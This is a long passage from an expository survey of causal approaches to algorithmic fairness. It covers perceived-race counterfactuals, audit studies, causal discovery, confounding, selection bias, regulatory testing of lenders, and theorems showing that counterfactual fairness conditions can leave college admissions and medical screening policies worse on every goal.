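Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, consider what a decision-maker, such as a loan officer, would have done if he or she had perceived the applicant as a member of another race. The experiment's subject is then the decision-maker, so the analyst doesn't have to imagine the applicant living a different life. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, places the start of the treatment at the moment the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic. An analyst may adjust for facts fixed before that moment, but anything afterwards may be a result of the perception.

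This timing can affect a court case. Kohler-Hausmann describes an expert for the US Justice Department who used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to study whether deputies in a North Carolina county treated Latino drivers more harshly after stopping them. The judge objected that the expert had not adjusted for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the deputies. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, that adjustment could hide discrimination, because deputies who see a Latino driver may provoke a different reaction or describe the same behaviour differently.

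Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues agree in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) that focusing on perception can sometimes resolve the difficulty. For example, researchers can change the name on a job application or hide a person's appearance.

However, the test leaves out everything that happened before the decision. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". For the Black loan applicant, the test would detect the 3 points the officer takes off for her name, but not the effect of segregation on her school and address.

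Changing perceived race is even less useful as a test for an automated system that does not receive race as an input. The hypothetical lender's model would pass such a test despite the large gap in its approval rates. Kohler-Hausmann gives a parallel from policing. Commanders who decide where to send officers already know the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, so an analyst has no earlier moment at which to change their perception.

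Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived*, argue that the original objection also applies to perceived race. Perceiving someone's race and perceiving their other relevant qualities are often parts of the same act, so an experiment cannot vary one and hold the other fixed. An officer who thinks less of a diploma because of the name above it judges the diploma and the race together, rather than judging the diploma neutrally and then adding a penalty for race. The dispute matters in practice because, as they note, researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

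However, most people would call it discrimination if the officer marked down the diploma because of the name, and swapping names would reveal that. The result is still informative, even though the objection weakens the claim that the experiment isolates the effect of race alone.

### Names and other signals

An alternative is to stop treating race as a single variable. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide it into elements, some of which researchers can vary, and study how people respond to a particular racial cue. This allows precise experiments on elements such as dialect or neighbourhood. Kohler-Hausmann replies that the elements get their effects from belonging to the bundle, so isolating one may change its effect.

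Weinberger also objects that calling a name part of race does not explain how researchers choose the names. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with names they had selected using birth records and a survey. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American names, because people in the survey did not perceive them that way. The names they chose were useful only because employers would take them as information about race.

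Weinberger treats a name as a *signal*. The researcher changes the name to what it would be if the person belonged to the other group, leaving the person's race the same, and observes whether the outcome changes. Weinberger compares this to measuring the effect of a painting's authenticity on its price. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. Authenticity is valued by social convention, yet being authentic is not the same as having a certificate. Similarly, race can be socially constructed without being identical to the names and appearances by which people recognise it.

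The approach also covers studies in which nobody alters a signal directly. One study compared the racial make-up of drivers whom police stopped by day and by night, assuming that officers could not see a driver's race in the dark. A larger share of minority drivers in daytime stops than in night stops would be evidence that police respond to race.

Kohler-Hausmann agrees that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but gives a different account of why. If a man and a woman apply for a job with identical résumés and skirts, and the employer prefers the woman, the result shows sex discrimination only if we think employers should accept men in skirts. Audit studies with ordinary résumés seem conclusive because almost everyone agrees that the applicants deserve equal treatment. Weinberger accepts that such judgements help determine what to vary, but argues that a court still needs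 the counterfactual to distinguish an employer who rejected someone because of race from one who just disliked that person.

Weinberger seems right on this point, at least when the signals are few and easy to separate, which they often are not. Weinberger describes a play that restaged the first 2016 US presidential debate with a man speaking Clinton's words and a woman speaking Donald Trump's. Many spectators disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, partly because he smiled so much. This does not show that the original audience was free of sexism, because people may interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's. A better test might change the smiling too, but gender also affects how viewers interpret tone, posture and interruptions. The more of these the test changes, the closer it comes to comparing two different people.

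The loan applicant's file is easier to alter than a live debate, but if only her name were changed, the officer could still infer her race from her school or address. A researcher would have to change those too or accept them as legitimate grounds for the decision. A name or address may also convey class, and Weinberger concedes that the proposal cannot separate race from class.

Weinberger leaves aside decisions that discriminate through indirect proxies. For example, changing a postcode would not distinguish the invented lender from the flood insurer, because it can alter both firms' decisions.

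### Keeping race fixed and changing the circumstances

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, propose a test in which race never changes. They use *backtracking counterfactuals*, which explain a different outcome by different starting conditions. All the equations stay as they are, so there is no intervention and no need to assume modularity. For the refused loan applicant, the test examines what would have had to be different about her circumstances, as a member of her own group, for the lender to approve her. It has five steps:

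1. Infer the background factors that produced the person's record.
2. Hold fixed her race and anything else she could not change, and draw new values for the other background factors.
3. Run these values through the original equations and the decision model.
4. Keep the draws that lead to the outcome of interest, such as approval.
5. Compare the circumstances in those draws with the circumstances that lead to the same outcome for the population as a whole or for another group.

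The comparison uses an *opportunity set*, S, which contains the changeable variables that an analyst believes represent opportunity. With an asterisk marking the alternative version of a variable, the individual test requires that for every outcome y*,

Pr(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = Pr(S* | Ŷ* = y*)

The left side describes a person with features x in group a who actually received outcome y. The right side describes everyone.

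Bynum and colleagues give the example of an employer that hires anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority. Suppose half of each group is qualified. In the draws that lead to a job, minority applicants are qualified 100% of the time and majority applicants 50% of the time. The figure for the whole population is 67%, so the employer fails the test. This shows, without changing anyone's group in the model, that minority applicants have to meet a higher standard.

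It can also find unfairness in a blind model. In the invented town, members of group 0 live in the west, and so receive a loan, if their background factor U_P is at least 0.2, but members of group 1 need at least 0.8. If the opportunity set contains U_P, the lender therefore fails. But an analyst might measure opportunity by the postcode itself, which produces the opposite verdict:

| Opportunity set | Lender that refuses the east | Lottery open to everyone |
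|---|---|---|
| Background factor U_P | Fails | Passes |
| Postcode | Passes | Fails |

The lender passes in the second row because everyone it approves lives in the west, whatever their group. The lottery fails because its winners from group 0 live mostly in the west and its winners from group 1 mostly in the east. An analyst who measured opportunity by postcode would therefore approve the discriminatory lender and reject the lottery.

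Bynum and colleagues tried the test on the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. They divided students into a racial majority and minority, and first-year grades into high and low. For each of four models, they compared what each student would have needed for a given prediction with what students in the other group would have needed. The models were a random one, one that used all the data, a blind one that used only LSAT scores and grade-point averages, and the counterfactually fair one based on residuals.

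The first opportunity set contained only the parts of the LSAT score and grade-point average that race and sex did not explain. The random and residual models should pass the test with this set, because neither uses anything that depends on race in the assumed causal model. The second set added the LSAT score itself, and all four models failed, because even random predictions cannot remove an existing difference in LSAT scores between the groups.

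A simulation of hiring with two age groups had the same result. No model passed when one qualification was unequally distributed between the groups and counted as part of opportunity. Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness in such cases requires changing whatever produced the imbalance, such as unequal access to training. Their conclusion is a useful warning to a university that wants to fix unequal schooling by adjusting its admissions software. The test is less helpful for choosing between models, because all of them can fail it.

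If people consider the imbalance acceptable, they can remove the qualification from the opportunity set, and some models then pass. As with resolving variables, someone has to make this moral judgement before the calculation begins. Analysts also have to decide what a person could have changed. If they treat an address as changeable, they may imply that the applicant should move, even though she lives where she does because of segregation.

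Many applicants would ask whether they would have been approved had they been of another race, and backtracking does not answer that. It also still needs structural equations, and different equations can fit the same data. In the alternative version of the town's equations, members of group 1 live in the west only if their U_P is *below* 0.2. The lender would still fail the test based on U_P, but the explanation of what the refused applicant lacked would be reversed.

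## Whether the causal graph can be known and reviewers can spot proxies

Every causal test described so far relies on a model that someone has to supply. If one arrow in that model points the wrong way, the verdict on a lender can reverse, and the error may not be detectable from the lender's records.

Suppose a lender serves two religious groups of equal size in a city with two districts, Hill and Valley. Three quarters of group 1 live in Hill, and three quarters of group 0 live in Valley. The lender's approval rates are:

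| | Hill | Valley | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Group 1 | 60% | 20% | 50% |

Religion and district could be correlated because people move to be near their place of worship, or because they take up the religion of their neighbours. In the first case, the arrow runs from religion to district. Belonging to group 1 lowers applicants' chance of approval by 20 percentage points within each district, but it also makes them more likely to live in Hill, which raises their chance by 20 points. Religion therefore has no overall effect on approval. In the second case, the arrow runs from district to religion, so changing people's religion would not change where they live. Belonging to group 1 would then lower the average chance of approval from 60% to 40%.

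An auditor looking for an overall effect would clear the lender under one graph but not the other. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, analyse the same pair of graphs and note that the direct effect does not depend on the disputed arrow. Here the direct effect is 20 points under both graphs, so the dispute matters only to people who also count indirect effects. Asking residents whether they moved or converted first might settle it, but most audits have more variables and fewer people to ask.

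### Graphs learned from data

*Causal discovery* algorithms try to work out the graph's arrows from the data. A common one, PC, starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the pair is independent, either overall or among people who share the same values of some other variables. It then looks for unlinked pairs that become correlated once a third variable is held fixed, a sign that both cause the third. Other patterns often don't show which way the arrow points.

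The PC algorithm would infer the wrong causal graph for the city of Hill and Valley because it assumes faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. Both groups have a 50% approval rate, so PC would remove the link between religion and approval and miss the 20-point penalty. Religion and approval are correlated within each district, so it would also conclude that both determine where people live.

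Binkytė and colleagues tested several algorithms on 100,000 artificial records from a known graph with six variables and seven arrows. PC, FCI and GES directed four arrows correctly and left three undirected, and no amount of extra data would have settled the direction of those three. LiNGAM can direct every arrow if the relationships are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. It recovered the graph with uniform noise but not with bell-shaped noise.

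They then applied causal discovery algorithms to the COMPAS data on reoffending. Depending on the graph, the estimated total effect of race on violent reoffending ranged from 5.0 to 12.5 percentage points. Two of the four algorithms produced a direct arrow from race to reoffending. With age and sex treated as proxies, one of the possible graphs from the PC algorithm implied 9.6 points of indirect discrimination against non-white defendants. Reversing the arrow between race and age changed this to 6.4 points in favour of non-white defendants.

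The arrow between race and age makes no sense in either direction, because neither causes the other. They are probably correlated because of who ends up in the dataset. The researchers had constrained the algorithms only to place race, sex and age before prior offences, and prior offences before reoffending. Binkyte and colleagues, in their work on causality and law, recommend that experts in the field correct a discovered graph.

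However, graphs drawn up with experts can differ greatly from those found by algorithms. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) studied how gender affects deaths among 299 heart failure patients. The best of four algorithms found only 10 of the 27 links in a graph drawn up with a specialist. The estimated direct effect of gender was −6.9 percentage points with the specialist's graph and +3.2 with the graph from FCI, one of the algorithms. The change of sign could easily be noise, because the first estimate had a standard deviation of more than 39 points. More clearly, FCI's graph moved every medical factor but one from the indirect effect to the spurious effect, which some writers do not count as discrimination. The specialist's graph is not a reliable standard either, because it relies on one person's judgement and contains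 loops, which these methods do not allow.

Even the same algorithm can give different answers on the same dataset. Binkytė and colleagues ran PC on the Adult census data and found no direct arrow from sex to income. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, also ran PC on Adult but found one, perhaps because they included different variables. In their comparison, GES found no path from race to income, while FCI could fully direct only the path from marital status. Zanna and colleagues warn against reading a missing path as evidence that race has no effect.

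Developers can also ask a language model which variables cause which. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) reports that one model produced markedly different graphs depending on whether the researchers asked about pairs of variables or the whole graph. In its case study, no method, with or without a language model, reliably recovered the path that the fairness conclusion depended on. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, found that their own language-model method produced few indirect paths and the lowest estimate of bias. They caution that the method may have missed variables that matter for fairness. A lender that can choose its discovery method would have a reason to prefer one that gives a low estimate of bias.

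### Hidden common causes

A graph can omit a common cause even if every arrow in it is correct. Suppose belonging to group 1 lowers exam marks by 5 points. Families in group 1 also tend to be poorer, for reasons outside the graph, which lowers their marks by another 5 points on average. A model that omits family wealth attributes all 10 points to group membership, so a college that relies on it adds 10 points to every mark in group 1. But an applicant from group 1 would have scored only 5 points more in group 0, so the adjusted mark favours group 1 by 5 points. Anyone who regards the poverty as part of what race is would say the college was right to add 10.

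*Sensitivity analysis* does not try to find the hidden cause. It calculates how much harm a hidden cause of a given strength could do, and leaves experts to judge whether that strength is plausible. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, do this in four steps:

1. Fit a causal model with no hidden causes, and train a counterfactually fair predictor on its residuals.
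2. Fit a second model in which the background factors behind different features are correlated, with a chosen strength between −1 and 1.
3. Use the second model to work out what each person's features would have been in another group.
4. Give these features to the predictor and average the squared change in its predictions.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 for stronger correlations shows how quickly the fairness guarantee breaks down. With three or more features, an optimiser searches for the most harmful combination of correlations within the chosen limit.

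Kilbertus and colleagues applied the method to the law school data and to a 2014 survey of National Health Service staff in the UK, using job satisfaction and similar measures to predict health in the survey. In the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as the correlation moved away from zero, then only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9. In both datasets, unfairness stayed lower than with two ordinary predictors, one of which did not use the protected attribute.

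This result is less reassuring than it sounds. The researchers measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions would change if a person belonged to another group. The ordinary and fair predictors were therefore not compared on the same measure. The hidden causes also linked features such as grades and LSAT scores only to each other, never to race. In a purely linear model, such links would do no harm, because the residuals would still consist only of background factors that race does not affect. The poverty in the exam example is more dangerous because it is correlated with group membership.

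### Selection into the dataset

Bias can also come from how people are selected into the data. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of a researcher who uses trade union records to study hiring. To add numbers to their example, suppose an employer hires half of its liberal applicants and half of its conservative ones. All the liberals join the union, but conservatives join only if they get the job. In the union's records, the employer will appear to have hired 50% of liberals and 100% of conservatives.

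Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that selection undermines most models used for counterfactual fairness. These models usually assume that background factors are independent of the protected attribute. For the law school data, this means that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would have had the same distribution as those of the women who applied. But some of those men might never have applied as women, for instance because people would have discouraged them from a legal career.

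The assumption can sometimes be tested. Women make up about a third of the records in the Adult dataset but about half of the population, so a woman's chance of being included is roughly 0.475 times a man's. If the usual models were right, this ratio would hold for every combination of features. A woman's chance of inclusion would be 0.475 times what it would have been had she been a man, so it could never exceed 47.5%. But the dataset includes everyone in the underlying census data who meets fixed conditions, such as earning more than $100 a year. Women who met them were certain to be included, so no model of the usual kind can get the counterfactuals right.

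A predictor built on such a model still satisfies demographic parity in the data, for the reason Rosenblatt and Witter gave, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that its "counterfactuals" have no clear causal meaning. Several methods described earlier, including FairPFN, reported results on Adult. Those results show how the methods behave when their assumptions hold, but they are much weaker evidence about what would have happened to real people.

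The test assumes that sex is effectively assigned at random in the general population, as treatment is in a large randomised trial. Fawkes and colleagues do not extend this assumption to race, because a child's race is correlated at birth with family education, wealth and neighbourhood. The usual models are therefore doubtful for race even before anyone selects a sample.

### Fairness under several graphs at once

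If experts cannot agree on a causal graph, a developer could try to make a predictor that is fair under all of their graphs. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) shows that exact counterfactual fairness is usually too strict for this, because each extra model adds constraints until the only predictor that satisfies them all gives everyone the same score. The paper therefore requires only that, under each candidate model, changing a person's group changes the prediction by at most a small amount ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

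Suppose one expert thinks belonging to group 1 lowers exam marks by 10 points, and another thinks it lowers them by 4. A college scores applicants as w(X + cA), where X is the mark, A is the group (0 or 1), w is the weight on the exam and c is the correction. Moving an applicant from group 0 to group 1 changes the score by w(c − 10) according to the first expert and w(c − 4) according to the second. Both changes are zero only if w = 0, which means the exam does not count. With c = 7, the changes are −3w and 3w. A college that tolerates a difference of 3 points can then use the exam at full weight (w = 1), but one that tolerates only 1.5 must halve that weight.

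Russell and colleagues' algorithm makes this trade-off automatically. It minimises prediction error plus a penalty for every difference larger than ε under any candidate model. The developer then chooses the smallest penalty weight that keeps the differences within the limit.

A peer reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS objected that the method still needs a finite list of fully specified models, and that it is unclear where this list would come from. This is a serious limitation, because if both experts forget about family wealth, a compromise between their models will omit it too. The method is more useful when experts disagree about a question with a few known answers, such as whether having a job directly affects a student's chance of graduating.

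### What a regulator could certify

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, avoid the need for a graph of society by examining only the bank's own calculation. The bank tells the regulator which inputs it uses and how it computes them, and lets the regulator run the model. It can also ask for some inputs, such as salary, to be *allowed* even though they correlate with a protected attribute. These are the resolving variables of earlier sections. The regulator then makes four checks:

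1. The other inputs reveal almost nothing about the protected attribute beyond what the allowed inputs already reveal.
2. The bank computes its inputs from applicants' data in the way it described.
3. The declared inputs reproduce the bank's actual decisions, so it is not using anything else.
4. Changing an applicant's protected attribute, with the allowed inputs held fixed, never changes the decision.

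For the first check, write W for the allowed inputs and Z for any combination of the others. The bank passes if, whenever the data include enough applicants,

|Pr(A = a | W = w) − Pr(A = a | W = w, Z = z)| / sd(A) < ε

Here sd(A) is the standard deviation of the protected attribute and ε is a threshold the regulator chooses. In the invented town, learning that someone lives in the east raises the probability that they belong to group 1 from 50% to 80%. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the result is 0.6. The check also covers combinations of inputs, so it would catch M and B, which reveal race only together.

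The second check guards against hiding a protected attribute in an allowed input. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that converts salaries into an internal currency and changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321, so the model can use the salary to determine the applicant's sex.

The fourth check can give odd results, such as failing a bank that has never refused anyone. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, and its data list both as low for women and high for men, so it approves everybody. If the regulator allows salary as a factor, the check keeps a woman's salary low while changing her sex, which raises her recorded impulsivity. The model would then refuse her, so the bank fails.

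Checking every possible applicant is also impractical. A model with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants, and Chockler and Halpern prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. But a regulator can sample real applicants and try the few possible values of the protected attribute for each.

A blind bank passes the fourth check automatically, as long as none of its inputs is computed from the protected attribute. Detecting proxies therefore depends mostly on the first check, which measures only correlation. The invented lender and the flood insurer would both fail it unless the regulator allowed the postcode. Chockler and Halpern expect banks to argue that business necessity justifies allowing certain inputs, so the regulator would have to make the hardest judgement about proxies before testing begins. The regulator would also need data on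 race, and might miss combinations of inputs that a bank with better software could find.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose treating causal claims as audit evidence. A lender would publish its causal graph before using a model and label each path as allowed or forbidden. It would sign a record of each decision's inputs, prediction and graph version, and store it so that auditors could detect later changes. This would stop a lender from choosing, after a complaint, whichever graph excuses its decision.

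Auditors would calculate a *causal harm rate*, the share of applicants whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed only along the forbidden paths. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested this on 10,000 synthetic applicants, loosely matched to published figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority. The rate was 1.2% with no built-in discrimination and 43% with direct discrimination against women. When the researchers left the direct arrow from sex to the decision out of the graph, the rate for the discriminatory model fell to 1.2%, well below their 5% limit. The lender's signed records would then be genuine but would support the false conclusion that the model was not discriminatory.

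The test of proxy discrimination is also hard to interpret. The simulated lender penalised applicants over 55, and the researchers report a harm rate of 39% with age as a proxy for sex. But in the published equations, age does not depend on sex, so changing an applicant's sex should not change their age.

Zanna and colleagues suggest a more modest record, the *Causal Card*. It lists the graphs an analyst considered, what those graphs leave out, and whether each finding is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. "Unresolved" is a legitimate result, and analysts must not claim that a system is fair because they found no unfairness under one graph. The card sets no threshold for acceptable disagreement, so an institution under pressure to approve a model could still explain the disagreement away.

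### What human reviewers notice

All of these proposals depend on people recognising a suspicious input. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether they do. Participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. They saw real profiles from the lending site Prosper, to which the researchers had added either the applicant's gender or their university. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so university could act as a proxy for gender. The researchers trained models to be biased against women or people from women's colleges.

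Each participant saw ten profiles with the model's predictions, received some information about bias, and then judged ten more. In each set, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. There were six versions of the experiment:

| What the profile included | What participants learned halfway through | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | The model is biased | With or without |
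| University | The model is biased, and models can use proxies | With or without |
| University | The model is biased, and how strongly each university correlates with gender | With or without |

The explanations were charts of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. They helped people notice the bias when the chart included gender, but not when it included university. A chart can show that attending a certain college lowered an applicant's score, but a reviewer can recognise this as gender bias only if they know that the college is for women.

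Noticing the bias did not lead to fairer decisions. Participants who saw explanations tended to agree with the biased predictions more often, whether the bias was direct or through a proxy. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, even after they could no longer see the model's predictions. In another, by Schoeffer and colleagues, explanations that highlighted protected features made people overrule the model more often, sometimes making the outcome less fair.

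Telling people about the correlation worked better. When the model relied on university, participants became significantly better at recognising the unfairness if they learned about both the bias and the correlation, or if they received only part of this information along with explanations. They also predicted on-time repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants, which narrowed the gap between men and women. Better detection thus accompanied fairer decisions in this case, if fairness means demographic parity.

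It is unclear how far this would carry over to a bank. The participants were not loan officers, and the researchers had just told them that the model was biased, so they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The link between a women's college and gender is also obvious once someone points it out, unlike a link that involves a combination of spending habits. A US lender that is not allowed to ask about race would have to estimate such correlations before disclosing them.

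## Whether enforcing causal fairness leaves people better off

Enforcing a causal fairness condition could do harm even if a college knows the correct causal graph and everyone agrees on which paths are unfair. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that such conditions usually lead to decisions that are worse for all of the college's goals, including admitting more students from a disadvantaged group.

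### A college with two goals

In the example, race affects applicants' educational opportunities. Those opportunities affect applicants' preparation and their scores on an admissions test, and preparation also affects the scores. The admissions committee sees only race and the test score. Whether an applicant graduates depends on preparation and on whether this college admits them.

The committee wants its students to graduate, and it also wants to admit more students from an underrepresented target group. The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

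u(x) = Pr(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · G

where G is 1 for members of the target group and 0 for everyone else. Committee members may disagree about λ, the weight on diversity. With λ = 1/4, a member is indifferent between a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating and another applicant with a 75% chance.

A policy is *Pareto dominated* if the college could fit the same number of places with another policy that at least one member likes more and no member likes less. It is *strongly* dominated if every member prefers the alternative. The policies that are not Pareto dominated form the *Pareto frontier*. Members can reasonably disagree about which policy on the frontier to choose, but none has a reason to choose a strongly dominated one.

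Every policy on the frontier uses a cut-off for each group. To see why, suppose the college admits one applicant and rejects another from the same group who is more likely to graduate. Swapping them would raise the expected number of graduates without changing diversity, so every member would prefer the swap.

With two groups, the college sets two cut-offs, but choosing one determines the other because the college has to fill its places. *Counterfactual equalized odds*, one of the conditions in the paper, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. A single free choice of cut-off can meet both requirements only by luck, and a slight change in the applicants would break the match. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that any policy that meets this condition is strongly dominated for "almost every" distribution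 of applicants, which means that exceptions are possible but extremely unlikely.

The proof assumes that committee members agree on how to rank applicants within each group, and that no large cluster of applicants has exactly the same value. It also covers principal fairness, a related condition, and some versions of path-specific fairness. Demographic parity adds only one equation, so a college can sometimes achieve it without leaving the frontier.

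The 2022 paper presents this theorem as covering counterfactual fairness too. The same four researchers and Sam Corbett-Davies later wrote a longer article, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), which notes that the proof does not work when the condition must hold for every combination of features the committee sees, as Kusner and colleagues' definition requires. The case against counterfactual fairness therefore depends on a second theorem, with a harsher conclusion.

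### Why counterfactual fairness can require a lottery

The invented town is small enough to show how the second theorem works. Let the lender use both race and postcode, and write d(0, east) for the chance that it approves a member of group 0 who lives in the east. Members of group 0 live in the east if their background factor U_P is below 0.2, and members of group 1 do so if it is below 0.8. Counterfactual fairness then requires the following:

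- People from group 0 in the east would also live there as members of group 1, so d(0, east) = d(1, east).
- People from group 1 in the west would also live there as members of group 0, so d(1, west) = d(0, west).
- People from group 1 in the east would have a 25% chance of living there as members of group 0, so d(1, east) = 0.25 d(0, east) + 0.75 d(0, west).

Substituting the first equation into the third gives d(1, east) = d(0, west), so all four chances are equal. The lender has to approve everyone, refuse everyone or hold a lottery with the same odds for all.

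The general proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of approval. Fairness requires their chance to equal the average of the chances they might have had in another group. That average can equal the highest chance only if every chance in it does. So if these applicants could have had any of the features found in that group, everyone in the group must have the highest chance. Applying the same requirement to everyone else then shows that they have it too.

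At the college, this means the test score cannot affect admission if an applicant with any given score could have had any other score as a member of another group. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but not by score.

The college can avoid the lottery when it is certain what score each applicant would have had in the other group. If belonging to the other group would change every applicant's score by the same amount, the college can set cut-offs that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

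However, it may be impossible to tell from data whether a lottery is required. Under the alternative equations for the town, if members of group 1 had instead belonged to group 0, those in the east would live in the west and those in the west would live in the east. The lender could then fairly approve group 0 in the west and group 1 in the east and refuse everyone else. Both sets of equations fit the town's records perfectly, but the lender needs a lottery only under the first set.

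The theorem also assumes that the decision depends only on recorded features and chance. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm draws values of U_P at random, so it could avoid the lottery only if a drawn value counted as a fixed fact about the applicant that would be the same whichever group they belonged to.

### The simulated applicants

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the target group, to a college with places for half of them. With λ set to 1/4, the best policy under each of five causal fairness conditions was strongly dominated. Counterfactual fairness required a lottery, and so did a version of path-specific fairness that forbade only the path from race through opportunities and test score to the decision.

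The equations behind the simulation make it possible to estimate how much the lottery costs. They imply average test scores of 51 in the target group and 60 among other applicants. Approximate results for three policies are:

| Policy | Admitted from the target group | Share of admitted students who graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 62% |
| Higher-scoring half of each group | 16,700 | 77% |
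| Same cut-off for everyone | 10,400 | 79% |

The second policy admits as many target-group students as the lottery, and more of its students graduate. The college could admit a few more target-group students than the lottery does and still have more graduates. The second policy also satisfies demographic parity, which sacrifices much less here than counterfactual fairness does.

### Diabetes screening without race

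*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diabetes screening. A blood test can detect diabetes early, but it takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only for people whose risk is above about 1.5%. The paper uses a US health survey of about 18,000 adults to estimate this risk from age and body mass index (BMI), with and without race and ethnicity.

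Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and BMI. A blind model gives both the same estimate, which is too low for the Asian patients and too high for the white ones:

| Patient | Blind estimate | Observed rate | Blind advice | Advice using race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | 1.15% | Nearly 2% | No test | Test |
| White, aged 40, BMI 20.5 | 1.9% | 1.3% | Test | No test |

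Under the blind model, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a test that is expected to benefit them, and about 9% of white patients are tested with no expected benefit. The blind lender makes the same kind of error when it assigns everyone in a postcode the average risk of its residents.

Counterfactual fairness would make the advice worse. If race affects BMI in varied ways but does not affect age, the second theorem implies that doctors should choose whom to test by age alone. Demographic parity would also do harm, because testing the highest-risk 85% of each group would require risk cut-offs of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.

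Ignoring race costs less than these errors suggest. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, analysed the same survey and assumed that detecting a case is worth 70 times the cost of a test. If a test costs $100, the 30-year-old Asian patient with a 2% risk gains about $40 on average from having one. But 84% of Asian patients get the same advice whether or not the model uses race, and for most of the others the expected benefit of a test is close to its cost. Using race is therefore worth an average of $7.77 per Asian patient and about $1.50 per person overall.

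*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, found that at least 95% of people would get the same recommendation whether or not race was used. The gains from using race were larger when treatment was scarce. If only the riskiest quarter of patients could get statins, using race would raise the net benefit to Black patients by about 15%.

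Doctors may therefore have good reason to accept the drawbacks of ignoring race when tests are plentiful. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes having to guess patients' race, or ask them about it, to calculate their heart risk, which threatened to spoil an otherwise patient-centred visit. Both papers also mention the worry that using race in risk scores encourages people to see racial differences in health as biological.

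The diabetes example does not carry over directly to lending. Patients and doctors both want an accurate estimate, whereas an applicant with a high risk of default may still want the loan. On the US loan platform described earlier, adding race to the model would have made it more accurate but would have cut approvals for Black applicants.

### Fairness as a right

Defenders of causal fairness can reply that people have a right to decisions unaffected by their race, and that a college may not violate this right to produce more graduates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that someone might prefer a fair process on principle, or because it earns trust and so leads to better results later. The theorems can't refute this, because they judge policies only by graduation and diversity. A committee member who also valued the process could prefer a policy that is dominated on those two measures.

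But the right would have to be surprisingly broad to justify the lottery. Many people think that race should not affect admission, but few of them would say the same of test scores.

People who oppose using race in admissions can also appeal to a right. Taking the higher-scoring half of each group requires a different cut-off for each race, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Under the theorems, any policy that fits the number of places is feasible, whether or not it is lawful. A single cut-off would avoid using race, but it would admit about 6,300 fewer target-group students than the lottery, so it does not dominate the lottery.

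### Injustice in the college's goals

Others may object that the college's idea of a good outcome already reflects past injustice. Its utility function favours applicants who are likely to graduate, who often went to better schools. The weight on diversity corrects for this between racial groups but not within them, so a poor applicant from the target group still ranks below a rich, better-prepared applicant from the same group.

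The function also rewards the college for students who would have graduated anyway. In the simulation, an applicant with the target group's average preparation has a 50% chance of graduating if admitted and 38% if rejected. For a very well-prepared applicant, the figures are 95% and 92%. The college prefers the second applicant, although admission would raise the first applicant's chance of graduating by 12 percentage points and the second's by only 3.

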